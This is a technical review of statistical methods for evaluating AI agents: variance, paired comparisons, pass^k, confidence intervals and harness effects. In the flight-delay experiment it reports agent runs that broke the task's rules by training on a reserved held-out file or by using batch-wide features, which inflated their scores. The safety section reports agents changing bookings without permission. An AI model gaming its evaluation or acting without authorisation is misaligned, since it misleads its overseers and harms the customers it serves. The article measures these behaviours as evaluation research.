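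Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting agents' scores with an intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. For agent A it is 0.12/0.21, or 0.57. They describe values below 0.50 as poor reliability and argue that an increase in accuracy is trustworthy only if this correlation rises too. That is a bad rule. An agent that always fails on 30% of invoices and always succeeds on the rest has a correlation of 1. If it improves to succeeding 99% of the time on every invoice, its correlation falls to 0. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low value can simply mean the tasks are similar in difficulty. The variance between runs, which they also recommend reporting, is more useful to an orchestrator.

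Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, to remove the randomness from its results. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is 1/4 either way, but at temperature zero a vendor can no longer reduce it by averaging runs. The vendor would also be testing a different configuration from the one its clients will use.

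### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose agent B, which now also finds some invoices harder than others, scores 0.75 at the importer. Both agents have done five runs on each of 200 invoices, and each agent's invoice averages have a variance of 0.138. If the orchestrator has only their separate profiles, it must add the variances. The standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.138/200), so the interval is 5 ± 7.3 points. Agent B could be anywhere from 2 points worse to 12 points better.

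If both agents worked on the same invoices, the orchestrator can subtract one agent's result from the other's on each invoice and average the differences. This largely cancels out the effect of some invoices being hard for both agents. With a correlation of 0.6 between the agents' results, the variance of the difference falls to 2 × 0.138 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.110, and the interval becomes ±4.6 points, which puts Agent B ahead by between 0.4 and 9.6 points.

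Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" because it requires no further runs. It only works if the two agents tend to fail on the same tasks. The original agent B had the same chance of success on every invoice, so its results would not have correlated with agent A's, and pairing would not have reduced the variance.

Pairing also requires results for each task, which a profile's rate and interval don't include. Vendors could publish pass and fail counts for each task in a shared test without revealing the tasks.

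Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison than for a single agent, because pairing cancels much of the variation between tasks but none of the variation between runs. With the figures above, the interval for the gap would be ±6.7 points with one run per invoice, ±4.6 with five and ±3.9 with unlimited runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, across millions of answers from many language models, the noise between runs in paired comparisons typically exceeded the noise from the choice of questions.

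Even so, 200 invoices are too few to find a gap of 5 points dependably. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a true gap δ 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level:

M = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

V is the variance of the difference on one task. With V = 0.110, the test needs about 350 invoices to detect a real gap of 5 points (δ = 0.05). With 200 invoices, it would detect that gap only 57% of the time. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap takes nearly 1,000 questions.

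An orchestrator doesn't always need a significant result, though. It has to pick one agent, and if A and B cost the same, it should pick the one more likely to be better. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that Bayesian methods give that probability directly. If the orchestrator starts with no preference, B is about 98% likely to be better based on the paired results and about 91% based on the unpaired ones, so it should choose B in both cases. Significance matters more if switching is expensive, or if a vendor wants to advertise that its agent is the best.

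Comparing many agents calls for more caution. Among ten equally good agents, about two of the 45 pairs would still differ significantly by chance. A simple correction divides the 5% error rate among the 45 pairs, which widens the interval for the difference between A and B from ±4.6 to ±7.7 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and applies it to six models on 1,497 shared questions. Claims about which model ranked above which held up only when the analysis used pairing and corrected for the number of comparisons.

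### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Programmers who test code-writing models often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, for jobs where an agent must succeed every time. For a task with success probability ρ, pass@k is 1 − (1 − ρ)^k and pass^k is ρ^k. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

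If c of n runs at a task succeeded, the unbiased estimates are:

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose four of five runs on an invoice succeeded and k is 3. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. All ten include a success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1. Cubing the success rate gives 0.8³, or about 0.51, for pass^3. This shortcut gives an estimate that is too high on average because it can count the same successful run more than once.

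Three agents with the same success rate can have very different scores:

| Agent | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 70% of invoices, always wrong on the rest | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Agent A (93% on domestic, 17% on foreign) | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 70% chance on every invoice | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

An average success rate therefore isn't enough to calculate pass^k. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) cites empirical testing in which an agent scored 97% on pass@3 and about 34% on pass^3. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would get the same figures (1 − 0.3³ and 0.7³), so they probably come from a calculation rather than a test. With the same average success rate, an agent whose failures were concentrated on certain tasks would show a smaller gap between the two scores.

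Real agents can show large gaps too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Every model used the same tools and instructions.

| Model | Success rate | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

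Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on the first measure and by 30 on the second. The standard errors that Li and colleagues report imply, by the variance formula, that differences between tasks account for about four-fifths of the variance for Claude Opus 5 and about half for Kimi-K3. Claude Opus 5 is therefore closer to the all-or-nothing agent, which helps explain why its lead is larger on the second measure. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 runs on 89% of the tasks, so it can do most of them, but not reliably.

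The right measure depends on how the client uses the agent. The pass@k score is useful only if somebody can recognise the successful run, as a programmer can with good automatic tests. A firm with five different versions of an invoice entry has no such test. If it enters each invoice once, it should expect 300 errors per thousand invoices from any of the three agents in the table of invoice agents, whatever the agent's pass^5 score. The pass^5 score would show whether the errors are concentrated enough in particular invoices for sorting the invoices to help.

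The estimates also need enough runs. With five runs per invoice, the estimate of pass^5 for a single invoice is either 0 or 1. Over 200 invoices, agent A's 0.49 therefore has an interval of ±6.9 points, wider than the ±5.1 for its success rate. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance for a single task after N runs:

Var = Σ w_r (ρ^(2k − r) − ρ^(2k)), for r = 1 to k

The weight w_r is the probability that two random selections of k runs out of N have exactly r runs in common. For an invoice with a 70% chance of success, pass^5 is 0.17, and the standard error of its estimate after 20 runs is still 0.13, so a profile can report pass^5 reliably for a large group of invoices but hardly for a single one.

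The formula gives very misleading results if its inputs aren't whole runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes an evaluator applying it to the automatic tests of a single program. Two hypothetical agents each submit one program that passes 40% of its tests. The program with ten tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and the one with five gets 1. For an invoice agent, the equivalent mistake would be to count the supplier, amount, currency and due date on one invoice as four runs.

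### Small tests and related tasks

The formula with 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The formula is unreliable for small tests. If an agent passes ten out of ten tasks, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it passes nine, the interval runs from 71% to 109%.

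Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 test results with known true success rates and between 3 and 100 questions each, then checked how often different 95% intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the standard interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, did not fix this. Two other methods came close to 95% even in small tests.

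One is the Wilson interval, from 1927. For a success rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

It includes every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, and it judges each candidate by the spread that this rate would produce. For nine out of ten it gives 60% to 98%, and for ten out of ten 72% to 100%. (The range of 56% to nearly 100% quoted earlier for nine out of ten comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which is more cautious.)

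The other method, which is Bayesian, starts by treating all success rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n runs, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For nine successes in ten runs, it is 59% to 98%. This is called a credible interval, and it contains the true rate with 95% probability given the starting assumption.

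The simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same distribution that the method assumes. When they tried other distributions, the method generally still did at least as well as the standard formula. Miller recommends the central limit theorem for tests with many questions, so the two papers' advice conflicts less than it seems to. Since Wilson and Bayesian intervals take no extra effort, a vendor might as well use one of them for any single-run test.

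Neither simple version works if a vendor feeds in five runs per invoice as though they were five invoices. Repeated runs are one example of a cluster, a group of results that tend to go together. Related tasks are another. Suppose the 200 invoices come from 20 suppliers, ten from each, and an agent that misreads one of a supplier's invoices tends to misread the others. Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this:

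SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different results i and j in the same cluster, with each pair counted in both orders, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum is about zero if results within a cluster are unrelated, while each cluster counts as a single result if they are identical. With a correlation of 0.3 between invoices from the same supplier, agent A's single-run interval would grow from ±6.4 to about ±12 points, the same as if the vendor had tested 54 unrelated invoices.

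The correction can be just as large in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 for maths problems translated into several languages, and only 1.10 for another reading test. The benchmark in *FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that collect facts about fruit-fly genes from research papers. It contains 7,397 expert annotations but only 100 genes, so the paper resamples whole genes to compute its intervals.

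Having few clusters is itself a problem. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests, and only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every test size. The vendor also has to decide which suppliers the claim covers. If the importer only ever deals with these 20, the sample already includes results for each of them, so the wider interval is needed only for a client with other suppliers.

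### Errors that no interval covers

All these intervals assume that the tasks are a random sample from the population the client cares about. For a firm with fewer foreign invoices than the importer, agent A's 70% is the wrong figure, and a larger sample from the importer would only make it look more precise. *Validity*, a chapter from a Stanford textbook on measuring AI, makes the same point about benchmarks. More questions and tighter intervals improve the estimate for the benchmark's own kind of question but provide no information about performance in deployment.

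Grader errors have the same effect. If the grader accepts one in ten of agent A's wrong entries, the measured success rate is 73% instead of the true 70%. With 200 invoices, the interval would probably still include the true rate, but with 10,000 it would narrow to ±0.9 points and exclude it.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes this pattern more generally. Standard confidence intervals leave out the effects of the evaluator's choice of prompt wording, temperature and judge model. These effects don't shrink with more tasks, so the intervals miss the true value more often in larger tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. An evaluator can account for part of this error by deliberately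 varying the prompt and the judge and including the resulting spread in the variance.

Nobody can tell from test results how much wider the interval around a reported success rate should be if the agent's configuration changes after the test. If a vendor tested an agent in March and replaced its model in April, the March results contain no information about the effect of that change.

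## Experiments that repeat identical runs

An agent's score can change between tests even if the configuration, tasks and grader stay the same. Several research teams have measured this variation by running identical configurations many times. Their results help an orchestrator judge how large a gap between two profiles must be before it is worth acting on.

### Ten rounds of one benchmark

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from real software projects. For each issue, an agent must change the code so that a set of automated tests passes. The experiment covered every combination of three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of these 12 configurations on the whole benchmark ten times.

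Most published scores come from a single round. In this experiment, the best and worst of ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. That gap would grow with more rounds, so the standard deviation is a better measure of how much scores vary. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each configuration's ten scores.

| Model | Harness | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
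|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

These figures fit the variance formula for a fixed set of tasks. If DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The observed 1.5 points implies that about half of the variance in its results comes from randomness between runs and the other half from differences between tasks. On a similar benchmark with 50 tasks, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. For an agent that solves 95% of 500 tasks, it can't exceed 1 point, so stronger agents' scores should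 vary less between runs, though the gaps between those agents may also be smaller.

At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely next token, so the same input should give the same output. But servers process many requests in parallel, and tiny rounding differences can change which token ranks first. The standard deviation didn't fall at temperature 0 for any of the six pairs of model and harness. It rose for four, but ten rounds are too few to show that the rise was real. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, which is another reason not to test an agent at a temperature its clients won't use.

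Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the spread to how early the runs diverge. Everything an agent writes becomes part of its later input, so one different word can lead to a different search, a different result and eventually a different fix. In one example, two runs at temperature 0 wrote the same 93 tokens about a class in the Django web framework, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

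For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median point at which runs first differed was token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, but the scores varied just as much at temperature 0. Early divergence explains how identical configurations can produce different results, but its timing doesn't predict how much the scores will vary. Many changes of wording presumably don't affect the outcome.

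By the same reasoning as in Miller's formula for the number of tasks, detecting a true gap Δ takes this many rounds per agent, where σ is the standard deviation of a single round:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 rounds per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. For a 1-point gain, the number ranges from 8 rounds at the lowest σ in the experiment to 51 at the highest. Thirty-six rounds of 500 tasks are 18,000 runs per agent, and the average run in this experiment used about 430,000 tokens. These counts apply only to the same 500 tasks, since extra rounds don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

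### Fifty-two runs at a single task

A benchmark score averages over many tasks, which hides much of the variation that a client with one important task would see. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, therefore studied a single task in depth. The agent has to improve a working program that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score is the chance that the resulting model ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. Guessing would score 0.5, a perfect model would score 1, and the original program scored 0.7148.

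Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka paired each of three harnesses with each of two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. With ten runs excluded for breaking the task's rules, the pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, so two runs of the same pairing typically differed by more than the average scores of the best and worst pairings did.

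The pairings did differ, since chance can't easily explain a gap of 0.0095 when an average over about 50 runs has a standard error of only 0.0015. But a client who tried each pairing a few times would often rank them wrongly. With three runs from each of two pairings that used the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

After another 156 runs on a larger model, GLM-5.3, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated how many runs different comparisons would need. Telling the best harness from the worst would take about 39 runs of each on GLM-5.3, 66 on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and 113 on GLM-5.3 Flash. These estimates are probably too low because they are based on the widest gap seen on each model, and ranking all the harnesses would take more runs. Switching the model from GLM-5.3 Flash to GLM-5.3 made a bigger difference, which could be detected with about 21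 runs of each.

The seven highest scores all came from the ten runs that broke the rules. Five of these runs trained on a labelled file that the rules reserved for checking results. The other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they had to predict, although each prediction was supposed to depend on one flight alone. Without these ten runs, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695, but the spread between the pairings' averages hardly changes. A vendor that advertised its best run would therefore probably be advertising one that broke the rules, even though only 3% of runs did.

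A client who needs one good result needs far fewer runs than one who wants to know which agent is better. Choosing the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the median score by 0.0081, and choosing from ten raised it by 0.0136. The choice relied on a separate set of flights with known outcomes and worked almost as well as choosing by the final score.

All the flights so far came from 2005 and 2006. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on a million flights from 2007, the average improvement fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and 33 of the 446 programs that followed the rules did worse than the original. The pairings' averages now differed by 0.0021, while the standard deviation within a pairing was typically 0.0060. More runs on the 2006 flights would have measured the improvement for that year more precisely, but most of that improvement did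 not carry over to 2007.

These figures come from one task, and the exact values will differ for others. The models ran on commercial servers whose operators could change them at any time, so some of the spread may come from the service. A client who rents the same models would face that variation too.

### When a ranking holds

In other experiments, repeating a test barely changed the results. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 258 tasks that involve reading images and then using software tools. Across repeats of whole tests, the standard deviation was below 1.3%, much smaller than the gaps between groups of stronger and weaker models.

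That is about the same amount of noise as on SWE-bench Verified. The ranking was more stable because the models were further apart, with success rates from 11.6% to 48.8%. What matters is the true gap divided by the standard deviation of one result. If two agents are equally noisy and their scores roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that a single comparison favours the weaker one is:

Φ(−gap / (√2 × standard deviation))

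Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the results of this formula for the three experiments, treating the reported averages as the true ones and using 1.3 points as the standard deviation for MM-ToolSandBox.

| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Chance of picking the weaker one |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst harness on GLM-5.3 Flash, flight task | 0.4 | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (48.8%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (48.1%), MM-ToolSandBox | 0.5 | 35% |
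| Best and worst harness on GLM-5.3, flight task | 0.6 | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, flight task | 0.9 | 27% |
| Two agents 2 points apart on SWE-bench Verified | 1.3 | 17% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (48.8%) and Kimi 2.6 (41.5%), MM-ToolSandBox | 5.6 | Below 0.01% |

The formula works well where it can be checked. On the flight task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the smaller model scored higher in 28% of comparisons between one run of each model. Even on MM-ToolSandBox, a single test can't reliably show which of the top two models is better.

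Some effects are large enough to detect without repeating the test. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 327 retail tasks that require finding the right tools among 1,665. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks normally and 11.4% when the benchmark disabled most of the useful routes to a solution. With 327 tasks, randomness between independent runs can't produce a standard deviation above 2.8 points, so one round is enough to detect a 40-point drop. Every model also faces the same disabled tools, so none gets an easier environment by luck.

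A test that compares several agents with similar success rates is more likely to put at least one pair in the wrong order. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. Their success rates were 81.5%, 79.6%, 73.7% and 72.2%. Mehta then simulated 10,000 single-run tests by picking one of the ten runs at random for each model and question, and 29.3% of these tests put the models in a different order.

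The second and third models were 5.9 points apart, so most of the errors must have been swaps within the top two or the bottom two. Mehta gives an interval of 28.4% to 30.1% for the error rate, but this covers only the randomness of the simulation. The rate would be much lower for four models with larger gaps and higher for nearly equal ones. Mehta also treats the ten-run order as correct, although 200 questions are hardly enough to establish that a 1.5-point gap would hold on new questions.

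Longer tasks may also give runs more chances to diverge. Mehta's agents had three tools and took about five steps per question. In a small test at temperature 0, two of the four models took exactly the same actions in every run of each of the 20 questions. The runs on SWE-bench Verified averaged about 31 tool calls, and temperature 0 didn't make their scores steadier.

### Consistent agents can be consistently wrong

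When Mehta's agents answered the same question ten times, they followed 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions on average, depending on the model. Agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used one or two sequences, compared with 41% to 65% where they used four or more. Part of this gap exists because hard questions cause both errors and variation. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy was weaker for three models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

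Taking the majority answer from three runs raised the accuracy of Mehta's agents by only 0.1 to 2.0 points, because they often repeated the same mistake. Voting would help the original agent B much more, since its errors are independent. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better. Three of the models were then right on 87% to 88% of the questions they answered, but they left 38% to 46% unanswered. The accuracy of the fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, rose by only about 1 point.

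A firm could use the same method by posting invoice entries if three runs agree and sending the rest to a clerk. This would catch many of agent B's errors, but it would miss any foreign invoice that agent A misreads the same way every time.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. They ran each question 64 times on two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that may require web searches, files and many steps, while FRAMES tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents. Both models in the table could search the web. The last column follows from the correlation and the variance between tasks.

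| Benchmark | Model | Success rate | Intraclass correlation | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES, 50 questions | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| FRAMES, 50 questions | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.09 |

On FRAMES, GPT-5 was the most accurate of eight systems and had the lowest correlation. Its result on a given question also varied more from run to run than GPT-4o's did.

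Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from GPT-5's higher correlation on the hardest level of GAIA that it was much more consistent than GPT-4o. That seems wrong, because GPT-5's variance between runs was about twice as large. GPT-4o failed almost every question almost every time, so its results hardly differed between questions. Its correlation was low because the little randomness between runs made up most of the remaining variation. An orchestrator that picked the agent with the higher correlation would be right to prefer GPT-5 here, but only because GPT-5 solved more tasks.

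Mustahsan and colleagues also advise 8 to 16 runs per question for simpler tasks and at least 32 for complex ones, because the estimated correlation keeps falling up to those numbers. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, it fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Most of that decline probably comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the questions' average scores as the variance between questions. With two runs per question, each average still contains a lot of randomness, which inflates the estimate. Subtracting the variance between runs of the same question, divided by the number of runs, would remove this bias, and fewer runs might then be enough.

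### Four kinds of reliability

Getting the same result every time is only part of what a client might mean by reliable. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed a broader definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, each in one harness per benchmark. The benchmarks were GAIA, with 165 tasks, and the airline part of τ-bench. They left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, and used the remaining 26.

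Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. Further runs used reworded instructions, broken tools or changed data formats.

| Dimension | What the tests measured | What changed in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, used the same actions in the same order, and cost about the same | Little progress; outcomes still varied a lot |
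| Robustness | How much accuracy survived tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions | Already near the maximum for failures and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence in its answers matched its results | Average confidence much more accurate; spotting individual failures improved only on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often the agent broke set rules, and how much harm that could do | Far fewer violations; severe ones rare |

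The overall score, which averages the first three dimensions, rose only slightly over the 24 months. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier than GAIA's open web searches do.

Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run but varied their order. Costs were also unpredictable, especially on GAIA. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also saw costs vary on the flight task, where three identical runs of one pairing would have cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 at list prices. An orchestrator with a fixed budget would therefore need more than an average price from a profile.

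Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because large models know more ways to approach a task. The measure of outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, probably contributes, because an agent that always fails a task scores a perfect 1. A newer model that succeeds 75% of the time on the same task scores only 0.25, although most clients would prefer it. Newer models may therefore be more useful even though they haven't improved on this measure.

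Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at each task should score 0 for consistency, but its estimated score from five runs would average 0.2.

**Robustness.** Most models handled changes in data format well, such as "flight_number" becoming "flightNumber" or 14:00 becoming 2:00 PM. They also handled tool failures well, which the testers injected with a probability of 20%. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search.

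Each robustness score is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Because chance can lower a score but can't raise it above 1, an agent unaffected by rewording would still average slightly less than 1. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, small differences between models are weak evidence that one is more robust than another.

**Predictability.** After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether those ratings are right on average, and discrimination measures whether successes get higher ratings than failures. If agent A reports 70% confidence for every invoice at the importer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the firm can't tell which entries to check. If it instead reports its actual success rates, 93% for domestic invoices and 17% for foreign ones, it is equally well calibrated, and the firm knows to check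 the foreign ones.

Newer models, especially Claude models, were much better calibrated on both benchmarks. On GAIA, their discrimination did not improve noticeably, and in some of the latest models it got worse. These models could estimate how often they would fail, but not on which tasks. Disagreement between repeated runs may give a better warning. In Mehta's comparison of three models, where a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, disagreement scored 0.65 to 0.74 at detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the models' own ratings.

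Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability. They calculate it as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Agent A would score 0.79 with its uniform ratings and 0.91 with the useful ones. But an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence also scores 0.91, even though its ratings give no indication of which tasks it will fail. The score therefore depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intend their metrics to be independent of it, and part of any rise in the score may reflect more capable models.

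**Safety.** On τ-bench, a language model checked the transcripts for violations such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity, which ranges from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a severe one.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average, but the safety score can still hide rare, severe violations. An agent that commits one severe violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits four minor ones. The profile of an agent that pays invoices should therefore count double payments separately from misspelled supplier names.

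## Experiments that change the harness, the task or the budget

Suppose agent A's vendor wants to switch to a model that ranks higher on a public leaderboard. The switch will help only if the ranking also holds in agent A's harness, on invoices, and at a price the vendor can afford. Several teams have tested how well results carry over by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness, the tasks or the budget. They disagree about how much the harness affects success rates, but most found that it can multiply the cost.

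### Rankings that change with the harness

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in each of four harnesses on three benchmarks of computer work. They also ran Claude and GPT in their vendors' own harnesses, which makes 22 pairings and 66 results. The clearest reversal came on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead in points |
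|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Each entry comes from one scored run per task. If the results are independent, the standard error of each gap is about 9 points, so Claude's lead in OpenHands could easily be chance. But the gap changes by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, about three times the standard error of such a change. That is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for this being the most extreme pair in the table. The harness clearly affects how the two models compare, but it is less clear that Claude is better in any of the four harnesses.

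Some mismatches between model and harness appear in the logs. PI puts no time limit on shell commands by default, and 34 of its runs on two of the benchmarks stalled in a final command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra usually sets its own time limits, which may be why it does well in PI. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures. This rule stopped 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept sending the same edit command without the text to insert.

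The best harness also depended on the tasks, differing between benchmarks for four of the five models. The exception was Kimi K3, which always did best in openJiuwen, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. Even that lead varied by subject. On a benchmark of professional workflows, openJiuwen was 25 points ahead of PI on 19 life-science tasks but 2 points behind on 18 computing and maths tasks. A vendor's own harness was not always the best for its model. Claude Code was the best for Claude on two of the three benchmarks, and Codex was never the best for GPT.

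*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested whether agents follow conduct rules in a simulated retail bank, such as the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a credit agreement. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in five harnesses. A case counted as correct if the agent did nothing forbidden and completed everything required. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had the best result of the four models (93.6% correct) when a second copy of the model reviewed every action, and the worst (82.1%) when it had to search for the rules instead of having the manual in its prompt. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stayed between 87.8% and 89.7% in every harness.

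The evidence for these rank changes is weaker than it looks. A test of whether the harness affects some models more than others gave p = 0.07, which Huyut rightly calls suggestive. The 156 cases are 39 scenarios in four versions each, but the tests treat the versions as independent. Qwen's 11.5-point drop amounts to 18 cases, which could come from as few as five scenarios. Still, a bank that picked a model from results with a reviewer and then deployed it with search would be taking a risk it could avoid by testing the model with search first.

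### How far a ranking carries over

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well a ranking of models holds up in other harnesses. Most of its data came from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a public comparison of agents on nine benchmarks. The study used 29,923 HAL runs covering 54 models and 13 harnesses, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately.

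Their method, generalisability theory, comes from psychological and educational testing. It splits the variance in results by source and asks what share reflects the differences that the test is supposed to measure. This share is the generalisability coefficient. For ranking models on one benchmark, it is:

G = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MH/h + V_R/(t × h))

V_M is the variance between models after averaging over tasks and harnesses. V_MT measures how much some tasks favour particular models, and V_MH does the same for harnesses. V_R is the remaining variance, including randomness between runs, and t and h are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. The formula omits any harness effect that is equal for all models, because it doesn't change their order.

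Adding tasks shrinks every term divided by t but leaves V_MH/h unchanged, so with unlimited tasks the coefficient would reach only V_M/(V_M + V_MH/h). For Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 web-browsing tasks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient from 0.148 to 0.153. With a single harness, a limit of 0.153 means that V_MH is about 5.5 times V_M. Even with unlimited tasks, an evaluator would then need about 17 harnesses to reach 0.75. Unlimited tasks would add at most 0.10 to the coefficient on any of the nine benchmarks.

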